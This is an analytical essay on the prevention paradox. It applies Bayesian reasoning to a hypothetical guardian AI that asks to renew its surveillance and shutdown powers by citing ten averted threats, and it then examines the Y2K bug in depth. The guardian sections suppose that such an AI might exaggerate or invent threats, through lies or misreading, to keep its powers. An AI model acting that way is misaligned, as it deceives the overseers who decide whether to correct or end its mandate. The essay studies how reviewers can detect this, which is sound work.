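# The Prevention Paradox: Judging Whether a Protector's Past Threat Warnings Were Real

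## What is the prevention paradox, and how much can a quiet record show?

The prevention paradox is that successful protection removes the evidence that it was needed. After a health service stops an outbreak in its first week, or a company repairs a fault before it brings down the system, the people who paid for the work see that nothing happened and ask whether there was any danger. Sometimes there was, but in other cases the period would have been just as uneventful if nobody had acted.

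The difficulty is greatest when a protector uses the absence of disasters to justify a request. Suppose a government gives an advanced AI system a mandate to protect the public from large-scale threats, with powers to monitor, seize and shut down whatever it judges dangerous. During its first term, the system issues ten warnings, each about an impending catastrophe, and acts on all of them. No catastrophe occurs. As the term ends, the system asks for its mandate to be renewed, claiming that it averted ten disasters. The people deciding have the text of the warnings, a list of the system's responses, and a period in which no catastrophe occurred.

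A guardian AI is a hypothetical system of this kind, and its reviewers are the people or bodies who decide whether to renew, narrow or end its powers. Each warning may have concerned an averted threat, which would have caused harm if the guardian had not acted, or an imagined one, which would have caused no harm even without protection. A guardian that warned of an imagined threat may have lied or sincerely misread its data.

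One source of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, so that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless states acquire far stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use it whatever the penalty, so the police would have to stop them before they acted. Bostrom sketches a scheme in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the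 wearers are doing, and human officers decide whether to intervene. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such powers would be worth their dangers. A guardian AI goes further than this scheme because the same system assesses the threat and acts on the assessment.

Bostrom writes that the public would probably back drastic measures after the ruin of a few great cities, but warns that without such incontrovertible evidence the will to act "may never materialize". His concern is whether a protector gets its powers in the first place. A guardian AI that already has them faces the same shortage of evidence when those powers come up for renewal, because the public never sees the threats it stops early enough.

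### Two meanings of one name

The phrase "prevention paradox" has an older meaning in medicine. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1981), in *Strategy of prevention*, used it for measures that do a population much good but offer little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* connects this to the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. If a drug halves a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000, a thousand people must take it for a year to spare one, and the other 999 gain nothing they would notice. Public health researchers still use the phrase in Rose's sense, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* uses it to explain why public support for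 broad preventive measures may be weak. But in Rose's paradox nobody doubts that the disease exists, since doctors can count the heart attacks.

The newer meaning, which is the one that matters for a guardian AI, spread with Covid-19. In April 2020 the German virologist Christian Drosten told *The Guardian* that Germany's intensive care units were half empty because the country had tested early and widely, and that people were now accusing the authorities of overreacting. The Malaysian health news site CodeBlue reported that Drosten called this the prevention paradox. It is also called the "preparedness paradox", which avoids confusion with Rose's meaning.

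People who use either name usually presume that the danger was real and that anyone who doubts it afterwards is mistaken. Drosten had good grounds for presuming this and could point to New York and Spain, where the hospitals were full. Reviewers of a guardian AI cannot presume it, because they have to find out whether the danger was real. After a quiet period, they could mistake a sound protector for an alarmist or make the opposite error.

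Judging a past warning requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the protector had not acted. In *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry illustrates this with the epidemic model that Imperial College London published in March 2020. The modellers expected half a million British deaths if the virus spread unchecked and about 250,000 under the milder measures that the government then favoured. The government switched to a lockdown, and the lead author, Neil Ferguson, lowered the forecast. Sceptics took this as an admission of error. Ferguson replied that the policy had changed and that the estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic was unchanged. Boudry argues that a critic of the lockdown should therefore consider how many people would have died without it, not how many actually died.

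That is logically correct, but Boudry concedes that the half-million figure may have been wrong for other reasons, such as a faulty assumption in the model. This concession matters a lot for reviewers, because the appeal to the counterfactual rebuts the argument "few people died, so there was no danger" for any forecaster whose warning led to action, including one who invented the danger.

### What ten quiet warnings are worth

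A quiet record is still some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its exact weight. In the theorem's odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here, the hypothesis is that the threat was real, the alternative is that the guardian imagined it, and the evidence is that no harm occurred.

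Let q be the probability that a real threat strikes during the period if nobody protects against it. Let e be the probability that protection stops a strike that would otherwise have done harm. A real threat then causes harm only if it strikes and the protection fails, which has probability q(1 − e). So:

P(quiet | real) = 1 − q(1 − e)

An imagined threat causes no harm in any case:

P(quiet | imagined) = 1

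For example, suppose a reviewer begins undecided, at 50%, about whether a threat was real. The guardian AI has described a grave threat, with q = 0.9, and has strong protection, with e = 0.95. If the threat is real, harm gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the probability of quiet is 0.955. After one quiet period, the reviewer's belief that the threat was real falls only slightly, to 0.955 / (0.955 + 1), or about 49%. Without protection, the probability of quiet given a real threat would have been only 0.1, and the same quiet period would have cut the belief to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%.

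Suppose the guardian's way of detecting threats is either sound or broken, so that the ten threats were either all real or all imagined. Suppose also that each real threat strikes or gets past the protection independently of the others. The probability that ten real threats would all pass quietly is then 0.955 to the tenth power, or about 0.63, and the reviewer's belief that they were real falls to about 39%. Fifty quiet periods under this protection lower that belief as much as one quiet period without protection.

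| Probability that protection stops a strike (e) | Belief that the threat was real after one quiet warning | Belief that the threats were real after ten quiet warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 39% |
| 0.99 | just under 50% | 48% |

(All rows start from 50% and use q = 0.9.)

The all-or-nothing assumption makes a quiet record stronger evidence than it would be if each warning were real or imagined independently of the rest. Under independence, quiet after one warning has no bearing on the other nine. The reviewer's probability that each warning was real falls from 50% to 49%, and the expected number of real threats out of ten falls from five to 4.9.

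For any values of q and e, P(quiet | real) is at most P(quiet | imagined), so a quiet record never counts in favour of the threat. If protection is perfect, the record leaves the reviewers' belief in the threat unchanged, and if protection is imperfect, the record lowers that belief somewhat. The guardian's "ten out of ten" therefore doesn't show that the threats were real. The record does support the conditional claim that if the threats were real, the protection was good. Ten real threats would produce a quiet record about 63% of the time with e = 0.95 but only about 0.25% of the time with e = 0.5. So the reviewers can more or less rule out a guardian AI that faces grave threats and stops only half of them, but not one that faces no threats at all.

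The table also shows that the better a protector is, the less anyone can learn from quiet. At e = 0.99, ten quiet warnings move an undecided reviewer by two percentage points. The record will not bring together reviewers who disagreed at the outset. At e = 0.95, a sceptic who starts at 10% finishes at about 7%, and a supporter who starts at 90% finishes at about 85%. Both can fairly say that the evidence gave them little reason to change their minds.

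A residual failure, meaning harm that gets through despite protection, is much stronger evidence than a quiet period. In the bare formula, a single one proves the threat was real, since imagined threats never do harm. In real life, an unrelated accident might resemble what the guardian warned of. If the chance of that is one in a thousand per warning, harm is 45 times as probable if the threat was real. A record of nine quiet warnings and one failure then leaves an undecided reviewer about 97% confident that the threat was real, against 39% for ten quiet warnings. It would take more than eighty further quiet periods to cancel the evidence from that one failure. This reasoning works only if the harm closely matches the warning, and the failure also counts against the guardian's competence. It doesn't help with the worst threats, because a society that waits for its defence against an engineered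 pandemic to fail may be unable to hold a review afterwards.

A very long clean record is itself suspicious. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.95, a hundred real threats should produce four or five failures, so after a hundred quiet warnings the belief that they were real drops to about 1%. *Too good to be true* (2016) analyses the general pattern, starting from a rule of ancient Jewish law that judges could not convict unanimously of a capital crime, because complete agreement suggested that something had gone wrong with the process. The paper's Bayesian analysis shows that when a hidden failure could produce the same agreement, extra confirmations stop adding confidence and can even reduce it. A guardian AI that sees plots everywhere would be such a failure. But a long quiet record can also mean that the protection is very effective. If it stops 999 strikes in 1,000, a hundred quiet warnings leave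 the belief at about 48%. The result depends heavily on e, so a reviewer whose only source for e is the guardian can't tell which explanation is right.

How the public actually responds to quiet is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) that people give less credit to a prophet whom everyone believed in time, so politicians have more to gain from handling emergencies than from avoiding them. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, reach a similarly pessimistic result with fully rational voters. In their formal model, politicians have private information about their own motives, and voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates while knowing that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, however, reports survey evidence of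 strong majority support for prevention. That support held when respondents heard counterarguments and when they had to trade prevention against higher taxes or disaster relief, and election results were consistent with it.

If the survey evidence is right, a protector need not lose public support when nothing bad happens. That is reassuring for a guardian AI whose warnings were sound, but less so for the reviewers, because a public that gladly supports prevention could also keep supporting protection against imagined threats for a long time.

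### What stays visible when protection works

The calculation assumes that reviewers can observe only quiet. They often see more, and how much more depends on what the protection did to the hazard.

Some hazards arrive even when people have prepared for them, so a reviewer can confirm that the threat was real. In October 2013, the Indian state of Odisha evacuated close to a million people before Cyclone Phailin came ashore, according to the World Bank's *India Averts Devastation from Cyclone Phailin* (2014). PreventionWeb (2015), a United Nations disaster-risk site, reports that no more than 47 people died, whereas an equally powerful cyclone killed 9,843 in the same area in 1999. It is less clear how much of that difference was due to the protection. The cyclones were 14 years apart, so better roads or sturdier houses could account for some of it. But a reviewer who has to divide credit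 among evacuation, roads and houses is in a much better position than one who doesn't know whether there was a storm.

Even so, it can be hard to tell how much credit a protector deserves. Hurricane Melissa in 2025 killed 32 people in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti and none in Cuba, according to official figures that the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) compiled in early November. Cuba had evacuated nearly 700,000 people well in advance and kept the population informed for a full week, according to WMO's *Brief Preliminary Report on Hurricane Melissa's passage through Eastern Cuba*. But the evacuation may not explain the whole difference between Cuba and Jamaica, because Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane and had weakened to Category 3 when it reached Cuba, according to the humanitarian information service ReliefWeb.

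Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, raised the same doubt within hours. The state had received no requests for search and rescue, which Governor Ron DeSantis took as a sign that residents had heeded the warnings, according to Entrevue's *Hurricane Isaias Hits Florida and Fades, Leaving Hundreds of Thousands Without Power* (2026). But the hurricane had also lost wind speed rapidly after landfall, according to Cyprus Mail's *Isaias kills two, leaves thousands without power after landfall* (2026). Either the residents' compliance or the weakening storm would explain the lack of requests. Research on near misses, events in which people escape an expected disaster by chance, suggests that the public will not agree on the lesson. People can take the same near miss as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant, according to the researchers' account on PreventionWeb.

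Protectors remove other hazards before they can do harm, as when engineers repair a defect or police break up a plot. Tabarrok's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty helped prevent the disaster predicted in the 1980s, but a critic of Tabarrok's had cited those warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated because the disaster did not happen. Reviewers of a removed hazard can examine what the protector found before acting, such as the faulty code, the plotters' materials, or the chemistry of ozone. This evidence can establish that a defect or a plot existed, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have followed, so q stays in dispute even when reviewers have the object itself. The argument over the Y2K computer bug is of this kind.

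The hardest hazards to assess are the ones that protection deters. Would-be attackers see that they are likely to fail and never begin, so there is no plot to break up and no material to seize. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a small model to separate deterrence from a control's direct effect. A preventive control, such as a hard limit on the trades an AI agent can place, removes a share c of the opportunity for a catastrophic attack. This directly multiplies the hazard by 1 − c. It also makes the attack less rewarding, and in the model attackers cut their effort by the same factor, so the hazard is multiplied by (1 − c)² overall. A control that removes half the opportunity therefore leaves a quarter of the hazard. Half of the original hazard goes because attempts fail more often, and a further quarter goes because attackers try less.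 Reviewers may find traces of failed attempts, but not of attempts that nobody made. If they see fewer attempts after the guardian AI takes up its post, the cause could be deterrence, or attackers could have lost interest for unrelated reasons.

Reviewers can partly test a guardian AI's claim that deterrence explains its quiet record, because some attackers cannot be deterred. Bostrom's argument for preventive policing depends on people who would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. A guardian has to intercept such people, and interceptions leave suspects and equipment behind. If a guardian justifies its powers by pointing to these attackers, it cannot consistently use deterrence to explain an empty list of interceptions.

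Weather forecasters can also earn trust through calibration, which does not depend on any single storm. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In May 2026 the US weather and ocean agency NOAA put the chance of a below-normal Atlantic hurricane season at 55%, a near-normal one at 35% and an above-normal one at 10%. The Rio Times' *Atlantic Season Ends With Just 1 Hurricane* (2026) reports that the season closed with ten named storms and one hurricane, against long-run averages of 14 and 7. One season cannot confirm that 55% was the right figure, since a forecaster who had given a below-normal season a 95% chance would look just as good or better. Over many seasons, anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes, and the comparison is fair because evacuating a coast does not change how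 many hurricanes form over the ocean.

If a guardian AI warns ten times that the chance of an attack is 90% "unless I act", and acts each time, nobody will observe what would have happened without its action. The AI was well calibrated if nine of the ten attacks would have come, and badly overconfident if none would have, but the record shows zero attacks in both cases.

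## Was the Y2K threat real?

The Y2K bug, or millennium bug, was a fault in how many computer programs stored dates. Programmers gave the year two digits, so that 85 stood for 1985, and assumed that every year began with 19. Such a program would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong that day. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming.

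Reviewers rarely have as much evidence about a hazard that was removed as they do about Y2K. Engineers could inspect and run the faulty code, and reviewers could compare countries and firms that did much less about the problem with those that did more.

### The fault and its repair

Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when programmers kept data on punched cards and storage was expensive. They did not expect their programs to last until the end of the century. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) explains that the shortcut causes errors when a program sorts, compares or subtracts dates from both sides of the century. To find the age of someone born in 1960, for example, a program subtracts 60 from the last two digits of the current year, which gives 39 in 1999 but minus 60 in 2000. A similar error had already occurred in 1992, when a 104-year-old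 American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was recorded as 88.

Many programs would run into the Y2K problem before 2000 because they processed future dates. The security engineer Ross Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, 90-day deposits 90 days before it, and current accounts at the millennium. A clock inside a machine, by contrast, would go wrong only after midnight on 31 December 1999. The National Academies' *Background*, the opening chapter of a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, draws the same distinction between systems that need the current time and systems that process a range of dates.

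The most thorough repair was date expansion. Programmers rewrote every two-digit year as four digits in the programs and stored data, and all connected systems had to change at the same time. Windowing, which was cheaper, left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Systems that exchanged dates needed the same dividing year, and the rule would fail once real dates reached that year. Other companies replaced their systems altogether. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because, according to Thomas, it made them more profit. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that most organisations outside the United States used an even simpler method, setting their clocks back.

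### Countries and firms that did little

The economist John Quiggin makes the sceptics' case most fully in *The Y2K scare* (2005). His main evidence is that places which did little about the bug had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Europe had no serious computer failures at midnight, and small businesses and schools that had ignored the bug reopened in January with few problems or none. Quiggin concludes that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K, and that for most systems they should have waited for errors to appear and repaired them then, a policy known as "fix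 on failure".

The argument treats Italy as a comparison group, so it works only if Italy really was less protected and about equally exposed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body that the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, tried to measure the difference. It divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, which served as a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. Thomas reproduces the results for three countries:

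| Country | Y2K spending | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

By this measure Italy made a substantial effort, half as large as that of the United States. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center labels the spending figures "1999". If they cover only that year, they leave out the period when the Americans were already spending heavily and the Italians had hardly begun. The US Commerce Department put the cost of the whole American effort at about $100 billion. Dividing that by the same number of lines gives about $580, or six times the Italian figure. The differences elsewhere were even larger, and the Center's final report (2000) gives a range across 50 countries from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

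Spending is also a poor measure of protection, because the price of repairs fell sharply. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of mainframe code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few pennies. A country that started late could therefore have spent a sixth as much as the United States and repaired just as much code. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work other countries did in the last two months of 1999, and how much multinational companies did on their behalf. It also admitted that little was known about how automated those countries' power and telephone networks were. Nobody knows the value of e for Italy in the earlier calculation, so the Italian result doesn't show what would have happened to a country that made no repairs.

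Late starters also benefited from other people's work. A supplier that corrected a product could send the correction to customers everywhere, and Thomas says this rescued countries and companies that had seemed to start too late. One of Quiggin's two answers is that shared fixes could not have saved Italy if safety depended, as the official account claimed, on checking vast numbers of individual devices. This is a good objection to the official account of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. It is weaker for packaged software, where a single patch could serve every user.

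Quiggin also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy Italy. For many systems, it probably could have. But somebody had to pay for the first tools and patches, so not every country could have waited. The suggestion also implies that there was something to repair.

The defenders' explanations have their own weakness, because they came after a forecast had failed and so deserve less weight than a successful forecast would. Official bodies had expected trouble abroad, and the Senate committee called its absence "somewhat surprising" before offering four reasons for it. Those reasons are plausible, and direct evidence supports the fall in repair costs.

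The sceptics have the stronger argument about small firms. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses, suggested afterwards that firms do not report problems they can fix quickly. It cited surveys from before the new year in which over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin replies that this describes fix on failure working well. The 70% figure partly supports both sides, since it implies that the fault was widespread but usually mild.

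### What Cambridge University found

Anderson reached a similar view of small organisations in a different way, and published it on 11 December 1999, when events could still have proved him wrong. He had earlier been fairly worried. In July 1998 he told colleagues at Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption such as local utility failures, a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures overseas, and only a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The bug was one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a well.

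The university then asked its departments to list and check their systems. Cambridge was a useful sample because its hundred-odd departments and thirty or so colleges did work ranging from treating patients and running particle accelerators to letting rooms. Most systems were sound, and most of the faulty ones were personal computers that needed only a manual date reset in January. In other cases the wrong date did not matter, as with a heart recorder whose tapes doctors read immediately. The university had to get rid of a few machines that could not be patched, including laboratory radiation counters and some door-entry and alarm systems. Anderson found no system whose failure would have been catastrophic. If an electronic door lock failed, for instance, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing.

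That conclusion assumes the manufacturers' repairs. Anderson reports that some systems, including all the affected major equipment such as magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers supplied in time. He therefore measured what Cambridge's own programme added to those repairs, which was very little. His survey can't show what would have happened if the manufacturers had also done nothing. Anderson was asking the right question for small business owners, who had no influence over manufacturers, and he thought that those who did nothing had probably acted rationally. He remained concerned that a large bank might fail to fix its central systems and find no workaround.

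### Winding the clocks forward

Engineers could test how an unrepaired system would handle the year 2000 by setting its clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler did this at its Sterling Heights assembly plant. The security system shut down, so nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At the Millennium Dome in London, so many error messages appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

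These tests are the defenders' best evidence because they show what a particular machine would have done if it hadn't been fixed. A reviewer who doubts that Chrysler's security system would have failed can look at what it did in the test. But a test of one system shows less about the consequences of its failure. Guards could presumably have forced a door at Sterling Heights, and an automatic shutdown is the safe outcome for a reactor, although losing several reactors in January would have strained the electricity supply. Thomas's list also leaves out the tests that found nothing, so it doesn't show how common the fault was.

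The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates, and 4% of those 83, or about three controllers, would have had problems in 2000. That is 0.4% of all the controllers tested. Kraft treated every controller as critical because a fault could leave food undercooked, and it would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor. So the search had some value for Kraft, even though it found few faults.

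The most consequential forecast concerned embedded chips. Billions of these chips were in hard-to-reach places, and faulty ones could only be replaced, not repaired. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of all embedded chips would fail. According to the Senate committee, analysts cut that to 0.001% after testing in the last quarter of 1999. A British government campaign had estimated that the world contained about 7 billion embedded systems, so the earlier rate implied 140 to 210 million failures and the later rate about 70,000.

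Kraft's 0.4% lies between the two. The sample had only three faults, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 1%. That range would exclude both official figures if the controllers were typical of chips in general, but they probably weren't, because factory controllers are more likely to keep track of dates than the chip in a sprinkler or a refrigerator. J. Greg Hanson, who led the US Air Force's $345 million Y2K programme, says in CIO Australia's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* that many chips did not run on calendar dates and that Y2K was mostly a problem of business software.

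Even a chip that failed a test might not have stopped anything. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* describes the risk as a chain of conditions, each less likely than the one before. The chip had to rely on a built-in date, the date had to contain the fault, the chip's job had to depend on the century, and the failure had to spread to something critical. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which had an incentive to stress the danger, reports that a "failure" in such equipment often meant wrong management information without interrupting service.

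### What 1999 could reveal about 2000

Quiggin argues that anyone could have seen by mid-1999 that the danger was small. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in the following year. If most of the rest fell in 2000, that year would have about twice as many failures as 1999. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already entered their 2000 financial year, and Quiggin knew of no critical systems that had failed. His best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore also zero, even without further repairs. He adds that forecasters had also predicted trouble for 1 January 1999 and 9 September 1999, which both passed quietly without causing anyone to reconsider.

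The argument is a sound case against *further* spending on financial software in the second half of 1999. It doesn't show that the earlier spending was wasted, because the systems that came through the 1999 tests had often undergone years of repair. They may have had few problems because the repairs worked or because the threat was small, and the same ambiguity applies to January 2000.

It is also weak evidence about clocks. A clock that will fail at midnight on 31 December works perfectly in July, and a Gartner chart that the Senate committee reprinted shows a separate spike for embedded systems at the turn of the year. A sceptic in 1999 needed chip test results to dismiss that spike, and those results arrived only in the last months of the year.

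A failure of the kind Gartner had in mind occurred in the last days of December 1999. Card terminals that HSBC supplied to British shops checked four working days ahead when processing a payment, and they began rejecting cards once that period reached into 2000. Retailers said the failure cost them $5 million in sales.

### Failures that got through

Hundreds of computer problems emerged after 1 January, and the Senate committee's list of examples includes incorrect water bills and problems with a spy satellite system. The most informative cases are those in which someone had not installed an available repair, because they show what unrepaired systems did. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open any of its accounts. The committee warns that it could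 not verify each incident or be certain that Y2K was the cause.

Some of the reports are doubtful. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shut-downs in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, citing a news page that is no longer online. The committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants, all quickly fixed, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center found no serious disruption of critical services anywhere. Both bodies are unlikely to have overlooked 15 shut-downs, so the claim should carry little weight. Y2K repairs caused other failures. For example, a faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

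The most serious known failure was in a hospital laboratory. From January 2000, a program called PathLAN miscalculated the ages of pregnant women having blood tests for Down's syndrome. Because the risk rises with the mother's age, more than 150 women in a high-risk group were wrongly told that their risk was low. One woman learned that her chance of carrying a baby with the condition was 1 in 150, not 1 in 570, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*. The error went unnoticed for four months at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions.

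These residual failures prove that the fault was real and could hurt people. They were unlike the blackouts and bank collapses in the warnings, so they are weak evidence for those warnings. Most of the failures were mild, but the repaired systems might have failed more severely if they had been left alone. Organisations generally repaired their most important systems first, so the failures came disproportionately from less important ones.

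A second set of failures may have appeared in January 2020, when the most common form of windowing reached its dividing year. The Senate committee had predicted in 2000 that such repairs would cause trouble when they expired. O'Gara (2020) cites a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 had been repaired this way. On 1 January 2020, New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* says this affected roughly 85,000 parking spaces and quotes a programmer who described other systems that had gone back to 1920. The connection to Y2K is uncertain. Sophos' *is the y2k bug alive after all* describes it as an allegation in news stories, and the city said only that the payment software had been set to end on that date. If the connection is right, the old fault was still there and did little harm when the repairs expired, but organisations had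 by then had twenty years to replace the systems that mattered most.

### Who supplied the evidence

Almost everyone who testified about Y2K had a stake in whether the threat was judged real. Thomas led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years. The Senate committee devoted part of its final report to its own contributions, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was describing the success of its own network. Gartner advised clients on the problem. Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1999 and was writing about events that seemed to prove him right.

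Their concessions therefore deserve particular attention. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell things, and says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. The Senate committee's report defended the spending but also disclosed that the chip estimate had collapsed. Quiggin grants that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems.

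Quiggin also explains why so few people inside the organisations objected. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if all went well and would be blamed, perhaps in court, for any failure, while one who spent too much ran almost no risk because they could always credit the programme for a quiet January. The Air Force study supports this. Staff could leave a possible problem alone only if they could guarantee there was no chance of error, and one unit took months to go through an inventory that included a Toyota Land Cruiser. Several technical managers told the National Academies researchers that the response had been excessive. Senior leaders had considered any disruption unacceptable, which the study calls reasonable given how they saw the threat.

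Nobody carried out a full review of costs and benefits. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on its programme was 17 pages long and contained no such analysis. The US President's Council produced about 30 pages, mostly on its own activities. The National Academies researchers had planned to study how critical systems break down, but hardly any did, so they studied lessons for management instead and declined to judge whether the effort had been cost-effective. Even the cost is uncertain. Estimates for the United States range from $100 billion to $225 billion, and part of the money bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

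### Four claims and a verdict on each

"The Y2K threat" was really several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

The Y2K faults existed beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone who read the code could see them, working systems failed in tests that set their clocks forward, and some unrepaired systems failed when predicted. Sceptics who call Y2K a hoax are wrong about this, but neither Quiggin nor Anderson calls it one.

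The claim that faults were common in embedded chips, which led people to inspect refrigerators and traffic lights, is false. The projected fault rate of 2–3% was at least 2,000 times the rate analysts predicted after testing, though some equipment, such as factory controllers, had enough faults to justify a search. The claim about chips was also the easiest to check in advance, because a laboratory could test a sample of them whether or not anyone was repairing them.

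Forecasters also expected failures to cascade, with one breakdown causing others across power, banking and trade. They were probably wrong, though the evidence is less direct. No cascade happened, but that could be because large companies had repaired the systems at the centre of the main supply chains. Better evidence comes from an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London in the early 1990s, which destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms and cut some banks off from their data for days. The computer industry had long claimed that an average firm would soon fail after such a loss, yet according to Anderson no firm was reported to have gone out of business. A bomb in one district is a milder test than simultaneous faults around the world, but this suggests that organisations cope without their computers better than the forecasters assumed.

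Whether it was better to repair in advance or fix on failure depends on the system. Repairing in advance was clearly better for a bank's central accounts. The bank where Anderson worked had altered its software so heavily that it could not install the supplier's corrected version without first removing most of its own changes, and it could not have left customers without accounts while it did so. For a small firm with a few personal computers, waiting was sensible. Quiggin would have made an exception to fix on failure for a few critical systems that must run continuously, but that exception would not have covered the Sheffield laboratory. Its program kept running and produced plausible numbers, so for four months there was no visible failure to fix. Systems that could fail unnoticed needed testing in advance, even if stopping them for a day would have been acceptable.

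The Senate committee judged the spending justified based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when the 2–3% projection still stood. A large programme was defensible on that information. Given what the tests later showed, a smaller one would have been enough, with thorough repair of large financial systems, checks on any software whose errors could go unnoticed, and little effort on chips and small firms. How much smaller is unknown, because nobody has worked out how the money was divided among these uses.

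## Does accuracy on checkable forecasts vouch for warnings that cannot be checked?

Engineers could test the Y2K forecast about embedded chips by examining a sample, but nobody could do the same for the forecast that failures would cascade from one industry to another. Many warnings contain both kinds of claim. Reviewers of a guardian AI can score the parts they can check, but must then decide how much a good score should raise their trust in the rest.

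### A warning as a chain

Suppose one of the ten warnings concerned an engineered pandemic. The guardian AI sent police to a laboratory, where they seized everything, and no pandemic followed. The warning consists of four claims, and the guardian gave each one a probability, assuming the claims above it in the table were true.

| Claim | Guardian's probability | Can reviewers check it after the raid? |
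|---|---|---|
| The material will be at the named site | 95% | Yes, by searching |
| Laboratory tests will show the stated transmissibility | 90% | Yes, with a sample |
| The group had the means to release it | 80% | Mostly, from equipment and records |
| Release would have killed a million people | 90% | No |

The claims about the site, the tests and the equipment are sub-forecasts, parts of a warning that reviewers can check whether or not anyone took protective action. Reviewers learn little from the check unless the guardian writes down the claims and probabilities before the police open the door and somebody else does the searching and testing.

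Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 62%. If the three sub-forecasts all turn out to be right, the guardian's figure rises to 90%, since only the death toll remains uncertain. A sceptic might accept the same three probabilities but give the death toll a 1% chance, because the pathogen might spread poorly among people or hospitals might contain it. The sceptic's figure rises from 0.7% to 1%. The raid has multiplied both estimates by about 1.5, so the guardian's is still ninety times the sceptic's. Counting only the chance of a million deaths, the guardian would credit itself with saving 900,000 lives on average, and the sceptic would credit it with 10,000.

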